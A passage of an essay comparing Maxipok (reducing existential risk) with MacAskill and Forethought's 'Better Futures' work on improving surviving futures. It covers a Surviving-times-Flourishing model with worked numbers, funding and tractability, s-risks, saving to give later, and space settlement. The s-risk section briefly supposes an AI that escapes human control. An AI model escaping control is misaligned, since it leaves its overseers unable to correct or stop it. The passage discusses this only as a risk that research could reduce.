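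A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that an AI with fixed goals would stay the same, because new evidence could change how it understands the concepts in those goals. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that any power that came to dominate Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that such dominance would last forever, but an effect that lasted a billion years would still matter enormously.

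### The best case for keeping Maxipok

It is easier to argue that a change will last than that it will be good. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* finds the arguments for lasting effects surprisingly robust but finds no evidence that we can predict whether those effects will improve the future. Immortality would change the future, but immortal people might entrench their prejudices or become much wiser. A space treaty signed now could prevent a harmful rush for resources or hinder a better treaty written later with the help of superintelligent AI.

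The most serious problem for work on trajectories is the difficulty of comparing surviving futures. People who try to change a constitution need to know which of two such futures is better, and they may have little evidence, whereas people who try to prevent extinction need to believe only that surviving futures are good on average. Some comparisons are easier. A global dictator would probably be more sadistic and narcissistic than the average person, as MacAskill notes, so preventing a dictatorship is quite likely to make the future better.

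Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi argue against a much stronger claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the far future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. A single important exception would refute that claim, but a rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be worth following if people do better with it than with the alternatives. Cotton-Barratt thinks their paper has not shown that people would do better by following its suggestions.

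He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. Most changes that could become permanent and move us away from the best outcomes might leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on a procedure for choosing them.

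These points make Maxipok a sensible default, but they do not justify ignoring a large and foreseeable harm, such as the one in the world-government example. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", which they define as events where our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Reducing existential risk still qualifies, but so might the rights of digital beings or the rules for dividing up space.

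### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill's "Better Futures" essays, published in August 2025, compare the two kinds of work more directly. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as the product of Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving (*S*) is the probability of avoiding a near-worthless future this century. Flourishing (*F*) is the value of the future if we avoid that outcome, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

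Suppose the chance of survival, *S*, is 80%, and the expected value of the future if we survive, *F*, is 10% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

The first four rows of the table use the essays' figures. The last row is for someone who expects surviving civilisations to converge on a future close to the best one.

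| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from guaranteed survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.4 |

The comparison depends mainly on *F*, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) argues that *F* is low. One of its models multiplies together the shares of possible value that civilisation achieves on many independent challenges. If there are ten challenges and civilisation achieves 80% on each, the future is about 11% as good as it could be. With 200 challenges, it is less than a billionth of a billionth as good. The answer therefore depends on how many challenges one lists. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* also criticises the model for leaving out negative values,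 since a serious moral mistake could make the whole future bad.

The larger scale of flourishing also depends partly on how survival is defined. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship with 1% of the best feasible value would therefore count as survival with poor flourishing, but by Bostrom's definition it could be an existential catastrophe.

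The essay adds that a world which needs saving from extinction is probably badly run. Suppose that a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, a badly run one has a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%, and we are equally likely to live in either. If our work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we save is then worth, on average, 1.9% as much as the best future, rather than the 10% we would have expected beforehand.

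Forethought very roughly estimates that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than that of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two factors roughly cancel, so multiplying all three would make work on flourishing about 100 times more valuable. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which is sensible caution given how little anyone knows about tractability.

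The estimate of tractability may still be too generous. Forethought relies on the rule that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of about 100, which fails when a problem includes benefits nobody can reach. The gap between a perfect future and one that is 10% as valuable may contain a lot of value that nobody can reach.

Asking what the next dollar would do is safer. Greaves and MacAskill assume that each $1 million spent on AI safety lowers existential risk by 1 in 100 million. With an 80% chance of survival, $1 million spent on flourishing would do as much good if it made surviving futures better by 1 part in 80 million. If growth in AI safety funding has cut the value of the next dollar there to a fifth of what it was, an improvement of 1 part in 400 million would be enough.

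For example, suppose that a $1 million campaign has a 1% chance of adding a clause to space law, the clause has a 1% chance of still mattering when people settle other stars, and it would then make the future 1% better. The expected improvement is one in a million, 80 times what is needed to match AI safety on the original assumption. But suppose the clause is almost as likely to do harm as good, with a 50.5% chance of making the future 1% better and a 49.5% chance of making it 1% worse. The expected improvement then falls to 1 in 100 million, which is worse than AI safety on the original assumption, but four times better than AI safety if the next dollar spent there does only a fifth as much good as assumed. Relative funding can therefore decide this choice, but only if we have some idea whether the clause will help.

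### Why so little money goes to better futures

The lack of funding is encouraging if it comes from a difference in values. People want to survive, so existential risk reduction is likely to get more money as the dangers become obvious. Hardly anyone cares as much about what happens to distant galaxies, so work on that may stay neglected even if it is valuable.

But the same indifference makes success harder. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone's agreement, but rules on AI rights or space usually need support from governments, often several. The owners of AI systems may also oppose giving those systems rights.

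EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) lists a post whose title asks whether increasing the value of futures is tractable. In a comment, Riche quotes an argument that this is much less tractable than reducing existential risk, because the far future is complex, evidence is lacking and robust projects are hard to identify. Riche also says that AI governance and technical alignment are among the best ways to improve futures in which humanity survives. Some of the most promising work may therefore already be funded as AI safety.

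Forethought's best evidence for optimism is that AI safety and biosecurity once looked intractable too. Early donors to AI safety had almost nowhere to give except the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, but now there are dozens of organisations. But fields that never found anything useful to do are easy to forget, so we can't infer from two successes how often neglected fields succeed. AI safety also took many years to develop, and Forethought accepts that work on neglected parts of flourishing looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

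Forethought also thinks that Coefficient Giving would not want to fund many of these areas. This is a bad sign if the reason is that the projects are weak, but not if the reason is that Coefficient Giving is worried about its reputation.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) lists possible projects and warns that many may prove misguided or harmful. The most convincing projects do not require us to know what the best future looks like. Many people oppose dictatorship, but few work on preventing leaders from using AI to seize power. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. These measures would reduce the risk of permanent dictatorship, whether we call that an existential catastrophe or merely a bad trajectory.

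Another proposal is for new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started after five years. Similar interim rules for space resources would give later generations a chance to correct mistakes, though powerful groups might still get bad rules renewed.

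Projects like these have a fairly clear goal and few people working on them, so their low funding is probably an opportunity to make progress. Attempts to decide how future people should use whole galaxies also get little funding, but this is at least as likely to be because no one can do much about that question now.

### Preventing vast suffering

Some donors care most about preventing futures with enormous amounts of suffering, known as s-risks. Making such futures less likely can improve the average future even if survival becomes no more likely.

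Suppose that 99% of surviving futures are good, worth +1 each, and 1% are terrible, worth −10 each, for an average of 0.89. Turning half of the terrible futures into good ones would raise the average by about 6%. If terrible futures were worth only −1, the same change would raise it by about 1%. To prevent terrible futures, researchers could study how to stop an AI from developing cruel or vengeful goals, so that even an AI that escaped human control would not torture anyone. Others could seek legal protection for digital minds.

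The main doubt is how likely such futures are. The commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that large numbers of people would not stay in lives worse than death if they could end them, except perhaps where somebody deliberately created suffering as a threat. But this assumes that the victims could choose to end their lives, which farmed animals cannot do and digital minds might not be able to do. *Introducing Better Futures* accepts that s-risks could be the top priority, depending on one's values and how tractable the work is.

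### Saving money for later

Patient philanthropists invest money now so they can give more later, when they may also know more. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $2.65 million in 20 years.

Whether it is worth investing money to give later depends on how much other people give. With logarithmic returns, if a field's funding grows by 50% a year while the investment grows by 5%, each year of waiting cuts the value of the gift by about 30%. If the field's funding stays the same, the gift becomes 5% more valuable each year, but a yearly risk of about 5% that the opportunity to help disappears would cancel that gain.

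Saving therefore suits neglected work on flourishing better than it suits AI safety. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* advises many people to build up skills or money until the field has more opportunities. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that large savings could pay for advanced AI systems to research the most important long-term questions just before or during a period of very rapid AI progress. If AI can do this work cheaply and well, donors could spend a great deal quickly.

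The main doubt is whether there would be time to use the answers. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant replied that the argument for leaving flourishing until later is overstated, and that a lack of urgency is a reason to wait only if somebody will do the work later. Money saved until after a lock-in might achieve very little.

### Settling space

Space settlement could protect civilisation by spreading people so widely that no single disaster reaches them all. It could also give them access to the resources that make the cosmic stakes so large.

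The main doubt about space settlement as protection is timing. *Why is it valuable to know whether space colonization is…* suggests that refuges on Earth may be a better investment while humanity can hope to reach Mars at most, and that the greatest dangers may have passed by the time people can reach other stars.

Settling space too soon could even do harm. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If whoever arrives first keeps everything, a brief lead on Earth could become permanent control of most of the resources anyone will ever use. *How to Make the Future Better* therefore suggests delaying settlement, or requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources outside the solar system. On Ord's figures, a century's delay would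 shrink the reachable universe by very little. The delay would be worthwhile if people used the time to agree on better rules, but a ban that only responsible countries obeyed would let everyone else claim those resources first.
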